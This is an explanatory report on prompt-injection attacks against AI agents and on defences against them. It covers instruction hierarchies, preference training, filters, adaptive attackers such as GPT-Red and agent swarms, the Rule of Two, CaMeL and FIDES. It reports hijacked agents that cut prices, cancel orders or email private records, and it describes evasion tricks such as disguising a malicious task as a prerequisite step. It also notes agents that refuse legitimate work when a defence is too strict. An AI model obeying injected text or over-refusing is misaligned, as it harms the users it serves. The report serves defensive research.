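A search of the news in October 2026 found no confirmed case in which a hijacked AI system had injured or killed someone. It returned only tests, such as the toy-hand demonstration in Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*. One search is far too little to rule out such a case. The tests are even weaker evidence of how often injuries happen, because the researchers used their own devices, toys and simulations to avoid hurting anyone.

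Some injuries would also be hard to recognise as the result of a hijacking. Investigators would probably examine a robot that knocked someone over. But if an elderly woman fell ill after missing her heart tablets for a week, her doctor would more likely suspect that she had forgotten them than that an email had hijacked an AI system.

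## Training models to resist and filtering what they read

To stop an injected instruction before it becomes a tool call, developers train the model to disregard orders from outsiders and add filters that check what it reads or what it is about to do. Both methods can stop most known attacks, but they do much worse when an attacker keeps changing the text until something works.

### Ranking instructions by source

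An instruction hierarchy ranks each source of text in the context window. In the version described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), system messages, which contain the model's basic rules, rank highest, followed by the application developer's messages, the user's messages, and the results of tool calls. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranking source. The home-care patient's request to pay her electricity company would therefore outrank an email's instruction to pay someone else.

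The model has to learn from examples to respect this ranking. In a typical training task, the developer's message contains a secret PIN and an order never to reveal it, and the user tries to extract it. A simple program checks the model's answer for the PIN, and reinforcement learning makes answers without it more likely. In other tasks, the developer bans a word or requires a fixed format.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.1 to follow such a hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues later tested it with text that imitated the model's own reasoning, a trick that also worked well in the public competition of March 2026. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of these attacks. The attacks came from a model trained to find weaknesses, so most human attackers would probably have succeeded less often.

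A ranking also helps little when the attacker's text contains no instruction. The false email about the patient's heart tablets worked because the assistant believed a claim that did not conflict with any of her orders.

### Showing the model a good and a bad answer

SecAlign, a method from 2025, uses preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers. Each example contains a request, some data with an injected instruction, and a preferred and a rejected answer. If the request is to summarise an email and the email contains an order to print a certain word, the preferred answer is a summary and the rejected answer is the word. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It also limits how far the model moves from its original behaviour, to preserve its other skills. The model is supposed to learn never to treat text in the data section as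 an instruction.

In the original test of Meta SecAlign, a version for agents, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, then used a program that rewrote its injections in response to earlier results, and it succeeded 96% of the time. StruQ, a related method that also separates instructions from data, failed in every case they tested. Both methods had taught models to resist particular kinds of attack, and that resistance did not carry over to new ones.

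### Filters and false alarms

A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It can check an email before the main model reads it, or the main model's output before the system acts on it. Companies like filters because they can add one without retraining the main model.

MELON, a defence from 2025, checks tool calls by running the agent twice. In the first run, the agent works on the user's real request. In the second, MELON replaces that request with a neutral one to summarise the results of the earlier tool calls. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction probably came from the data, and MELON raises an alarm. For example, it would raise an alarm if the agent paid the thief's account in both runs, because the second request doesn't call for a payment.

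A filter that blocks everything suspicious will also block harmless messages, and when attacks are rare, most of the messages it blocks can be harmless. As an invented example, suppose a company runs home-care assistants that read a million messages a month, and one message in 10,000 contains an injection. If the filter catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless messages, it stops 90 of the 100 attacks but also blocks 9,999 harmless messages, so fewer than one in 100 blocked messages is an attack.

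In general, let *b* be the share of messages that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages it blocks. The share of alarms that are real is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). The table applies this formula to four filters.

| Attacks caught | Harmless messages blocked | Real alarms per month | False alarms per month | Share of alarms that are real |
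|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 9,999 | 0.1% |

In the last row, attackers have learned to avoid the filter in the first row. The company still gets all the false alarms but stops only ten attacks.

A patient who receives 30 messages a day would get about one real attack a year, and the filter in the first row would wrongly block about 110 harmless messages, which might include the pharmacy's note about a late delivery. If the assistant asked her about each blocked message, she would soon get used to approving them.

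Checking only risky tool calls would cause fewer interruptions. If the assistant pays ten bills a month and the filter wrongly stops 1% of the payments, the user gets a false alarm about once every ten months. But the filter would not stop a hijacked assistant from deleting a reminder, because that would not count as a risky call.

Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked like ordinary office messages. One presented deleting a file as a company rule for rescheduling meetings. A filter strict enough to catch such messages would also have blocked many more harmless ones, and the filters they tested already raised more false alarms than the other defences did.

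### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published tests of twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or against a general attack program that had little computing power and was not adapted to the defence.

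In the new tests, an attack program repeatedly proposed several texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and rewrote the most promising ones. In one version, a language model did the rewriting. In another, reinforcement learning also changed the attacking model's weights to improve its attacks. The researchers chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence. When testing filters, they gave the attack program the filter's confidence score.

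| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the prompt | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside data | Over 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds wording optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
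| Meta SecAlign | Uses preference training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter the text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. A common way past Prompt Sandwiching was to present the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help against this, because the agent still appears to be working on it. To get past MELON, the attack program wrote an instruction that applied only in the first run.

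The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 participants collectively beat every challenge. In a 2025 comparison on selected scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automatic search succeeded in 69%.

These tests gave the attacker advantages that a real one may lack. A real attacker normally can't see a filter's confidence score and may have less computing power than a large AI company. Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers normally assume the attacker knows how a defence works, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. This is a good reason not to call any of the twelve defences robust, but they may still be useful against a careless attacker, and the researchers still recommend filters as one limited part of a defence.

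The same caution applies to newer results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes adding a short policy to an agent's instructions that tells it to ignore orders in tool results. With the policy, the success rate of one fixed attack on Inkling 1T, another company's model, fell from 43.4% to 1.1%, and the agent still completed as many ordinary tasks. For other models, the policy's effect on the share of ordinary tasks completed ranged from a drop of 5.2 percentage points to a gain of 6.6. Reflection notes that it did not test attackers who adapt to the policy.

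### GPT-Red and self-play

Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from older work on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. Those models became meaningfully more robust only when developers searched for new attacks during training. OpenAI had begun to do something similar by the end of 2025. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to find and fix weaknesses in the company's browser agent.

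GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026, is an attacking model trained on a much larger scale. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. It learned through self-play, in which an attacking model and several defending models train against one another. Each round has the same steps:

1. The software chooses a task, such as answering a question from search results, and a defending model.
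2. It chooses a place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as one search result or the body of an email. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as stealing a private key.
3. The attacker writes an injection, tries it on the defender and revises it until it is satisfied or runs out of time.
4. Automatic checks reject the final version if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something an outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
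5. The defender works on its task with the injection in place. The attacker is rewarded if it achieves its goal, and the defender if it resists and completes the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

A defender scored only on resisting attacks could get a perfect score by refusing to do anything. Using several defenders keeps the attacker from relying on one type of attack. In early runs with a single defender, the attacks often became very similar.

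OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its attacker model, GPT-Red, found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios rebuilt from the public indirect prompt injection competition, compared with 13% for people. GPT-Red had not seen these scenarios in training. It also attacked a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that set prices and took orders over Slack. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item costing more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

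OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The best-known result is that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. But in a direct injection, the user writes the attack, as in the PIN task. The home-care patient is more at risk from indirect injections in emails and web pages, for which the results were good but less impressive:

- When Wallace and colleagues replayed human attacks from the 2025 competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them.
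- When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.
- GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in tests with material kept out of its training. The material included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and a whole area of work, agentic coding.

Grading errors may explain some of the remaining failures, and OpenAI ran these tests without the protections that surround its products. OpenAI also says the training did not reduce the model's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. Nobody outside the company can check most of these results, because it keeps GPT-Red private for safety reasons. GPT-Red also had less practice with images and with conversations of several turns. The worm in *AgentWorm* used such conversations to persuade many of its targets.

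### A small attacker trained in stages

Researchers outside OpenAI soon trained their own attackers against the GPT-5.6 family. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) started with a small, freely available Alibaba model of about four billion parameters. They could send questions to the target and read its answers, but had no access to its weights.

Earlier methods of this kind made no progress against GPT-5.6 because every attack failed. The attacking model writes a group of *K* injections for the same task, and training shifts it towards those that did better than the rest. It learns nothing from a group in which all the injections fail or all succeed. If each injection succeeds with probability *s*, the group contains at least one success and one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*K* − *s*^*K*. For a group of ten, this is 89% when *s* is 20%, 1% when *s* is 0.1%, and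 zero when *s* is zero.

Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker on easier targets first, starting with GPT-5 nano, then GPT-5.6 Luna, and finally the more resistant GPT-5.6 Terra. Before each stage, they checked that the attacker could already succeed against the next target at least occasionally. The order mattered. An attacker that started on the older GPT-4o mini and then moved to Luna succeeded in only 1.4% of test cases within ten attempts.

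| Target | One attempt | Within ten attempts | Within ten attempts, earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% | 0% |

The tests came from AgentDyn, a collection of 560 injection cases in shopping, daily life and software work on GitHub. The attacker had trained only on the GitHub cases, so the overall rates are somewhat higher than they would be for new kinds of work. Against Terra, it succeeded within ten attempts in 58.3% of GitHub cases, 45.0% of daily-life cases and 31.7% of shopping cases. The final attacker succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a model it had not trained against.

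These results don't contradict OpenAI's, which were for GPT-5.6 Sol and used different tasks. But they show that high resistance to one trained attacker doesn't guarantee much resistance to another, even within the same family of models. They also show that a 0% success rate can be misleading, since testing Luna with only the earlier methods would have found no weakness.

### The attack swarm of November 2026

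In November 2026, Google DeepMind tested whether several cooperating agents could find prompt injections that a single attacker would miss. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used eight teams of two agents. Each agent could try up to 20 injections, so the swarm could make up to 320 queries per scenario. The agents shared notes on a whiteboard, saw one another's best attempts, and began with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. The swarm stopped as soon as one injection succeeded.

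The researchers wrote 100 scenarios with the help of Gemini. In each one, a user asks an agent to do a task that takes several tool calls, and the attacker can add text to the result of the last call. The attacker wants the agent to make a call unrelated to the request. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to get the agent to record specific blood pressure and heart rate readings. An attack counts only if the agent chooses the right tool and gets essentially every detail right in its next step.

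The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship model, was both an attacker and a target.

| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
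| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Argon also resisted in every scenario when Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash attacked it. When Argon was also the attacker, it failed in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in another 21 by the end. Testing only with the weaker models might therefore have made the problem look solved. Kurakin and colleagues found that the stronger attacker moved to promising strategies sooner and was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary part of the user's task.

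The swarm's attacks succeeded more often when it could learn from one scenario to the next. In one experiment, it started without any strategies but saved new ones after each success. Gemini 3.8 Flash then resisted in only 5% of scenarios at 150 queries, instead of 34%. The researchers ran this experiment only on Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Argon might also do worse against an attacker that learns between scenarios.

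The study also makes real attacks look easier than they are because the actions the attacker wanted were usually harmless. A model that wrongly records a heart rate might still refuse to send money to a stranger. The researchers chose harmless actions to measure whether a model follows the wrong person's instructions, rather than whether it recognises a crime. This limitation matters less in the patient's home, where moving a reminder or changing the heating looks harmless but may not be.

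The tasks were also artificial, and the attacker could practise on the exact situation it would attack, which a real attacker can rarely do. The researchers had turned off the filters and other protections around the Gemini models. In a smaller test with these protections on, the swarm used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash and succeeded in six of 80 scenarios. That test also used different tasks and a weaker attacking model, and allowed the swarm only 25 queries, so the result doesn't show how much the protections helped.

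With 100 scenarios, chance could move the 66% by about nine percentage points in either direction, which is small compared with the gap between Argon and the three open-weight models.

### Why success rates from different tests don't compare

Reflection tested the same three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with a single fixed message that posed as the user. They failed at most 0.2% of the time in two collections of tasks with 949 and 560 attacks, but in 99% of scenarios against Google DeepMind's swarm. Both results can be correct because Reflection's test used a known trick, while the swarm searched for a new one.

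Even the same experiment can produce very different success rates, depending on whether scenarios or attempts are counted. The swarm beat Argon in 34% of scenarios, but it made hundreds of attempts in most of them, so only about 0.1% of its queries succeeded. A company could report the 0.1% to reassure its customers, and a critic could report the 34%. Reflection gives both kinds of figure for its own model, Beam. The security company Gray Swan attacked Beam with a program that tried up to 200 times per scenario. Individual injections rarely worked, but a persistent search could succeed in most scenarios.

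Similar percentages can also come from very different tests. In the public competition of March 2026, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, almost the same as the swarm's result against Argon. But the participants were people, they were trying to get the model to take harmful actions, and they usually had to hide the attack from the user, so the two figures don't show which model is safer.

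A useful comparison keeps the attacker, its budget, the tasks and the definition of success the same. The swarm study does this for its seven targets, and *The Attacker Moves Second* does it for some defences, tested with and without an adaptive attacker. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking their twelve defences because they did not test them all with the same procedure.

### How much progress there has been

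Models have become much harder to attack with known methods. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. A criminal who copies an injection from a website will therefore usually fail against the best models. Because the success rates are already so close to zero, researchers can hardly use the competitions' attacks to measure further improvement.

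However, these low rates come from replaying attacks that people wrote for earlier models. CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed that new attacks can succeed far more often than old ones. The swarm study, where every model faced the same strong attacker, gives better evidence of progress. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 1% of scenarios, 3.8 Flash in 10% and Argon in 66%. Argon is also more capable than the Flash models, so better security training may not explain the whole difference.

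The same study shows that attackers benefit from better models too. A robustness figure therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, and it can become outdated when a stronger attacker appears. But developers can use their newest model to search for weaknesses before criminals have access to it. This helps their own customers more than people who use the three open-weight models, which the strongest attacker beat almost every time.

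Current evidence supports using the most resistant model available and adding a filter, since both stop many low-effort attacks, but it does not support giving such a model unrestricted control of a front door or a bank account. Kurakin and colleagues also recommend surrounding the model with several layers of defence rather than relying on hardening alone.

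## Designs that limit what a hijacked system can do

The attack swarm that Kurakin and colleagues built succeeded against even the most resistant model in a third of their scenarios. A developer can assume that attacks will sometimes succeed, and use ordinary code to limit what the model can do afterward. The thief's email may still mislead the home-care assistant, but he gets no money if the code around the model blocks the payment.

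### Fewer permissions

Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its current task needs. To summarise the patient's mail, the assistant only needs to read her inbox. If the software gives the assistant the payment and lock tools only for tasks that involve a payment or a visitor, an instruction hidden in the mail cannot make the assistant use them during a summary.

A login is too coarse to limit what a hijacked agent can do. OpenAI's guide for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026), Tran, Dhesi and colleagues propose blocking agents from sending data to anyone by default. Each task would then come with a narrow permission that specifies the destination, the kind of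 data and the purpose.

Li and colleagues list several agents similar to OpenClaw that have a built-in sandbox, including NanoClaw and Autobot. A sandbox is a closed-off area that can keep a malicious skill away from the owner's files, but it can't stop a harmful action that uses access the owner deliberately gave the agent. The home-care assistant has to reach the bank to pay a bill, so a sandbox that lets it do its job also gives it access to the patient's money.

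Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a simple form of least privilege. Before the agent read any outside data, a model removed the tools that the user's task didn't require. In their AgentDojo tests, successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent fell from 152 to 20. Half of those 20 were in banking, probably because the user and the attacker often wanted the same tool. An agent asked to pay a bill, for example, needs a payment tool, which an attacker could also use to steal money.

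### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts combinations of permissions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

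An attacker can steal private data through an AI agent only if the attacker's text reaches the agent, the agent has access to the data, and the agent can send the data out. If a task requires all three in one session, meaning within the same context window, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to approve the agent's actions.

The home-care assistant has all three. It reads email from strangers, has access to the patient's prescriptions, bank account and front door, and can send messages, make payments and unlock the door. The family could make it comply in three ways.

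| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from the daughter, the pharmacy and the electricity company | Write from the pharmacy's account after taking it over |
| Sensitive access | It searches the web and fills in forms but cannot see her mail, bank or prescriptions | Send it to a fake shop or waste its time |
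| Changes and outside communication | It reads everything and prepares payments, which she approves | Mislead her with a false summary |

The last version seems the most useful, but it shows a gap in the rule. Meta says the rule does not cover less serious effects of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer. But if the assistant falsely reports that this patient's doctor has stopped her heart tablets, she could die without the assistant changing anything.

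The rule also depends on what the developer considers sensitive. Heating controls can be sensitive, because a cold bedroom could harm a frail woman. A developer who overlooks this might count only two of the properties in an agent that reads web pages and adjusts the heating, when it has all three.

Splitting the work into sessions has a similar weakness. The assistant could read mail in one session and pay bills in another, each with a fresh context window. But if it saves a note in the first and reads it in the second, the stranger's text enters the second session too. Meta allows an agent to change its properties during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing all outside communication before it opens internal systems. This works because the agent can no longer send data out, even though the untrustworthy text is still there.

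Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and gives no measurements. It calls the rule a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Under the Rule of Two, a single email from a stranger makes the whole session untrustworthy. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in March 2025, tracks individual pieces of data instead. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which the model that has tools never receives untrusted text and a second model without tools processes it.

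Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that Google DeepMind found in his pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the reading model return a different address, so that the document goes to the attacker even though the plan is still correct.

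CaMeL closes this gap with labels and checks. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but no outside data. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python, which sets out the tools to use and the order of the steps.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
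3. When the program needs information from an email or document, the interpreter gives the text to a reading model without tools. This model returns a value in a fixed format, such as an amount or an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. It also keeps track of which values come from which others, so an address taken from an untrusted email is untrusted too.
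5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, as Hardy did the tokens in his solution to the confused deputy. Hardy's tokens carried the right to use a file, while CaMeL's labels describe a value and leave the decision to the policy. Both designs put the protection in ordinary code. CaMeL's two models can still confuse data with instructions, but the planning model sees no outside data and the reading model can't act.

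The design could also help with privacy. Willison notes that the reading model can be much smaller than the planning model and might run on the user's own computer. The patient's medical letters could then stay on her computer while a large model at an AI company wrote the plans.

### One bill and two false values

Suppose the patient asks the assistant to pay the electricity bill that came by email. The planning model writes a program that finds the bill, extracts the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. Her daughter has set a policy that any payment based on an email must go to an account the patient has already saved and be at most £100.

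| | Genuine bill | Thief's account | Inflated amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount returned by the reading model | £84 | £84 | £99 |
| Account returned by the reading model | Saved account | New account | Saved account |
| Source on both labels | Email | Email | Email |
| Result of the policy check | Payment allowed | Payment refused | Payment allowed |

The thief's hidden text cannot add another payment to the program, because the planning model never receives it. The text can still cause the reading model to return the thief's account number. But the policy does not allow payment to a number that came from an email and does not match a saved account, so the interpreter makes no payment.

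In the last column, an attacker makes the reading model return £99 instead of £84. The account is genuine and the amount is within the limit, so the payment goes through. The patient overpays her electricity company by £15, which she can probably get back.

A false value can do far more harm in other tasks. If she asks the assistant to update her reminders from the pharmacy's latest email, and the policy lets email set the times, a false time will reach her reminders in the same way. CaMeL prevents an email's sender from choosing the action, but it does not check whether the email's contents are true.

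Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a stricter policy that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. This would stop the £99 payment, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any other bill that arrived by email.

CaMeL also relies on the planning model to write a reasonable program. A planning model that has a backdoor, or that has been given a target for the heating bill, could write a harmful program without an outsider's help. The labels would not reveal this because all the data would be trusted. A policy that forbids temperatures below 16°C would still block a command to set a lower one, whatever the reason for the command.

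### FIDES and information-flow control

CaMeL is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data by source and sensitivity and enforces rules about where the data may go. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built another such system, FIDES. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one that marks it as trusted or untrusted and one that lists who may read it.

When FIDES combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter labels. Suppose the patient, her daughter and the pharmacy may read her prescription, but only she and her daughter may read her bank statement. Then only the patient and her daughter may read a summary of both, so the assistant can't send it to the pharmacy. If either document is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

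FIDES can enforce two main policies. An action with serious consequences may go ahead only if untrusted data has not influenced it, and information may go only to people allowed to read it. Developers can relax the first policy for individual inputs to an action, for example by letting an untrusted web search supply the text of a message but not its recipient.

CaMeL's planning model writes a program before the work begins, whereas the planning model in FIDES chooses one step at a time, like an ordinary agent. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a model without tools answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but the model's own context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks serious actions.

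Some tasks require the model to learn something from the text. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, which carries at most one bit of information, or to a short list of options, which carries three bits if there are eight. These answers carry too little information to contain an injected instruction, so a policy may allow the model to act on them. An attacker may still be able to change a no to a yes. This does little harm if the question is whether someone has asked for a meeting, but a great deal if it is whether the doctor has stopped the heart tablets.

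FIDES also doesn't stop people from inferring private information from an agent's actions. If the assistant contacts a heart clinic after reading a private letter, whoever runs the clinic's booking service learns something about the patient, even if the letter never leaves her home.

### How many tasks still get done

In their May 2025 paper, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack in which the attacker knows the agent's tools. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and what percentage of tasks the agent completed in runs without an attack.

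| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The result of zero successful attacks shows that the policy checks worked, but real owners would find it harder to decide which data to distrust. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew where attacks could come from, unlike a family setting up a home-care assistant. The researchers also excluded a few cases that AgentDojo had counted as successful attacks, some because the policy allowed the action and others because the attack only changed some text. By that standard, an attack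 that set a false reminder time would not count as successful if the policy allowed it.

The protection reduced the average share of tasks completed across the four settings from 84% for the ordinary agent to 50% for FIDES with policy checks. Adding the same kind of checks to an ordinary agent reduced it further, to 42%. The paper calls the loss modest, which better describes its results for OpenAI's o1. With that model, FIDES did only 6.3% worse than the ordinary agent, but the researchers had turned off the policy checks for this comparison. With the checks on, o1 completed 68% of travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle the variables better.

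Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, summarise the AgentDojo results for CaMeL, which was much more secure than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and removing unneeded tools, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *ToolFence* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo again and found it significantly slower than simple filters and prompt changes. One reason is that its planning model has to write a program instead of just choosing the next tool.

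### Attacks and improvements in 2026

In *AutoDojo* (2026), Ma, Li and colleagues tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that kept improving its injections but learned only whether each one had worked. On GPT-4o mini, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but the adaptive attacker got past four of them. One of the four, a filter called PIGuard, stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones. The attacker did not get past the fifth, Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make.

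Defences that restrict actions generally did better, although many of the ten either let too many attacks through or kept the agent from doing much of its work. Their advantage makes sense because new wording can change how a filter classifies an email but not where the email came from.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks were much more successful when the user's request left the action open, as in "Deal with my post". "Pay the electricity bill in my inbox" specifies the action but leaves the details to the email, while "Pay £84 to my saved electricity account" specifies both.

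Peters-Gill and colleagues found a way around CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to another. Suppose the home-care assistant summarises the patient's mail and asks a second agent to send the summary to her daughter. The assistant has labelled the summary as untrusted, but includes it in the request. The second agent treats the request as an instruction from its user, so its planning model reads the stranger's words as trusted text.

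In a demonstration with GPT-5.2, this led an agent to email private records to an outsider, even though all three agents in the system used CaMeL. The researchers had set no policies. A fixed list of permitted recipients could have stopped the email, but a rule based on labels probably would not have, because the outsider's address now seemed to come from the user.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, which preserves the labels. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The improvement from 0.2% to zero is tiny, so the demonstration is a better reason to use multi-CaMeL than these results. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was smaller with more capable models. It requires every agent to follow the same rules,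 which is much easier to arrange within one company's system than between several companies.

CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, so a program may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. CaMeLoT works out the possible sequences of steps in the program and tests them against rules about order. For example, a rule could require the daughter's approval before the front door unlocks. If a sequence breaks the rule, the planning model receives it and can add the missing approval. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

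### When a person has to approve

The Rule of Two relies on human approval when an agent needs all three properties. CaMeL can also ask the user to approve an action that a policy doesn't allow, such as sending an email to an unknown address. An attacker blocked by the code may therefore try to get a person to approve the harmful action.

People who have to approve too many actions may start to approve everything. Willison says this can happen even to experts, and gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email when he was jet-lagged. Costa and colleagues also warn of this approval fatigue. Neither source measures how often people approve a harmful request, so it's hard to say how much protection approval gives.

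A made-up example shows why the number of requests matters. Suppose the assistant asks the patient to approve ten actions a day, and one request during the year is malicious. If she reads only one request in ten carefully, the malicious one has a 90% chance of getting through. If ordinary code handles payments to saved accounts and she has to approve only two actions a month, she might read nine out of ten carefully, and the chance would fall to 10%.

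If a hijacked model writes the approval request, it can leave out the new account number. Ordinary code should therefore write the request from the actual tool call and highlight anything that has changed. This would expose the thief's account, but it wouldn't help with the false message from the doctor. A request to delete the heart-tablet reminder would be accurate, and she would approve it because she believed the message.

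An attacker can also divide a harmful plan into steps that each look harmless. In an example from Kurakin and colleagues, an agent lists the files in a folder, encrypts them and deletes the originals. Each step is routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. In the patient's home, an attacker might first get the assistant to update the daughter's phone number. A week later, he could ask it to let in a visitor, and the assistant would call the new number for approval.

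A rule like those in CaMeLoT could catch both steps if they were in one program. But it checks each program by itself, so it would probably miss them if they came in two separate requests a week apart. A better rule here would bar the assistant from ever changing the contact details it uses for approvals.

### Flexibility and high-stakes tasks

The main objection to strict designs is that they remove the flexibility people want from agents. The patient wants to say "Deal with my post" because she doesn't want to read it herself. CaMeL's planning model can't write a complete program for this request without information about what is in the post, and a better model couldn't either.

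Costa and colleagues found that the right actions in AgentDojo depended on what the agent read in 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed to complete required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Refusing was correct under FIDES's rules, but a user who had written the file would see only an agent that didn't work, and might turn the protection off.

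Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such rules himself. The patient's family would probably need good default settings from the assistant's maker.

Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) quotes a paper by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, and they consider the added security worth the loss of flexibility.

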